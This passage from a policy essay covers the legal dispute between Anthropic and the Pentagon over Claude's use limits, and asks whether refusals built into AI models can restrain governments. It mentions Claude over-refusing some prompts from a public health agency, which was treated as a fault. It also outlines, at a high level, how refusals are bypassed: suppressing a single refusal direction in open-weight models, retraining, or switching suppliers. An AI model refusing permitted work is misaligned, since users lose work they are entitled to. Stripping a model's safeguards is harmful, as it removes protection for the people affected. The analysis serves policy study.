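On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, Judge Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

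In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's side that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Michael similarly complained that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call during an operation to ask for an exception. A commander could not rely on that. If a company published fixed limits in advance, the commander would at least know what the system will not do, though he may still want a system without those limits.

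Neither ruling lets a company refuse a use and keep the contract. The protection Anthropic won in California came from the US Constitution, and it covers the company's speech more than its refusal. A company in a country without independent courts could not expect even this limited protection.

### Was human rights law part of the dispute?

In court, Anthropic relied on the US Constitution and federal statutes, and it did not base its refusal on human rights law. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supported using AI to defend democracies but argued that some uses undermine democratic values and others are beyond what the technology can do reliably. In his emails to the Pentagon, he added that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

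Five rights organizations raised international law in the California case in a brief supporting neither side. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) argues that the laws of war bind both Anthropic and the Pentagon, and that the military had already used Claude unlawfully in Iran. It cites the UN Guiding Principles but not the ICCPR, and it does not address domestic surveillance.

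In March 2026, Tech Justice Law's legal fellow Maddy Batt objected in *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* that Anthropic's limits would permit mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States. A limit based on the ICCPR would protect non-citizens too, because the treaty applies to everyone in a state's territory whatever their nationality. In *Anthropic’s line in the sand*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business also urged the company to align its policies with international law.

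The ICCPR would probably not have helped Anthropic in court, because American judges cannot enforce it and the appeals court's majority did not think the company's reasons mattered. Citing it might have helped Anthropic answer public criticism. Hegseth accused the company of holding soldiers hostage to the "ideological whims of Big Tech", and that charge is harder to make against a company that cites a treaty the United States has ratified.

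The General Services Administration has drafted a clause on "any lawful Government purpose", which Allison-Hope and Levine criticize. If it adopts the clause, civilian agencies may soon make the same demand as the Pentagon.

### Refusals that work before the act

Supporters of a ceiling on AI obedience have a good reply to the point about courts. A court acts after the event and needs evidence, a defendant and someone to carry out its judgment, while a refusal that a developer trains into a model needs none of these. If the agent does not match the faces, the protesters do not have to sue to have the list destroyed.

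In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's two limits were only contractual. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. If officials had broken the agreement on a classified network, Anthropic might never have found out. A refusal trained into the model could have worked there without the company watching.

Refusals built into a model do affect governments. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic treated this as a fault and worked quickly to fix it, which was reasonable given that the user was a public health agency. But this also means a built-in refusal lasts only as long as the developer is willing to keep it, and a government can pressure the developer.

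The appeals court's ruling adds to that pressure. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains in its petition that the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, a model that openly refuses an order could be a supply-chain risk, just like one that secretly corrupts the results. The case for open refusal depends on distinguishing the two. If the ruling stands, a company that builds refusals into a model for the Pentagon risks exclusion even if it is honest about them.

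### Ways around a refusal

A state can also avoid a built-in refusal by having someone else do the work. In 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple had designed the phone so that even Apple could not unlock it, and the company fought the order. Six weeks after the order, the FBI dropped the case because another company had found a way in.

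A ministry with enough money and engineers can train its own model without the refusals. For the face-matching order, it would not need a general-purpose agent. Dedicated facial recognition software, which the Moscow police probably used to identify Nikolay Glukhin, matches faces whatever the list is for. A refusal is harder to avoid when the work requires judgement on a large scale, such as reading the private messages of a whole city and deciding which ones are disloyal.

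Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download a copy, run it in private and change it. Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied thirteen open models and found that each model's refusals depended largely on one pattern in its internal activity. When they suppressed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. A ministry can use open models to escape a developer's limits, just as the International Criminal Court turned to open-source software to escape American pressure.

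Retraining a model is harder for a ministry if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because the ministry then has to persuade or compel the developer to do it. Hegseth threatened to compel a developer. Nobody has tested in court whether the Defense Production Act allows the US government to order a company to retrain a model.

The easiest way around a refusal is usually another supplier. Suppose five companies could do the work and each is 90% likely to refuse, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is

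$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so the ministry has a 41% chance of finding at least one that will agree. In practice, the companies' decisions affect one another. A company that has just watched a rival lose its government contracts has more reason to say yes, and it can tell itself that someone else would do the work anyway.

A refusal will rarely stop a determined state, but it can delay one. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude. A ministry that wants the protesters' names before next week's march may not have that long, and the search for another supplier gives more people a chance to object or tell a journalist.

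### What could strengthen a refusal

Most of the measures that would help need some part of a state to restrain another part, or to restrain another state.

An agreement among developers to refuse the same orders would be the best protection against a government replacing a developer that refuses, but none exists. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*. Microsoft (2026) also filed one, as did industry associations in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). These briefs did not commit any company to the same limits as Anthropic. Competitors that jointly refuse to sell something may break competition law, so legislators might have to permit such an agreement.

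Microsoft has already used a contract clause to cut off services to Israel's Unit 8200. A clause for an AI agent could also forbid the customer to get around a refusal by retraining the model or splitting up an order. But a clause binds only a customer that signs it, and a large customer can demand that the clause be removed and switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

A statute is stronger, because it binds the ministry whichever supplier it uses. Once the European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk systems start to apply, they will forbid police to run facial recognition on recorded footage in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The face-matching order would probably break that rule, so a law-following agent would decline it too. But the Act does not cover national security, and the ministry might well call the protest a security matter.

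Procurement law could also limit how a state punishes a supplier. A legislature could let agencies end a contract over a refusal but forbid them to ban the company from unrelated work. Judge Lin's injunction has roughly that effect for Anthropic, but no American statute clearly guarantees other companies the same protection.

Export controls can stop a rival from supplying a government that another company has refused. European exporters of surveillance technology need a licence if the authorities have told them that a buyer may intend to use it for internal repression, and American restrictions pushed Sandvine out of more than 20 countries. But governments do not apply export controls to their own ministries, and they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

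No independent body appears to check whether the models that governments run still refuse what their developers say they will refuse. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before officials use it, but they do so to check whether it suits the Pentagon. Auditors with security clearance could send the same test orders to the delivered model every few months and report the results to a parliamentary committee. They could not restore a refusal that someone had removed, but the committee would know it was gone.
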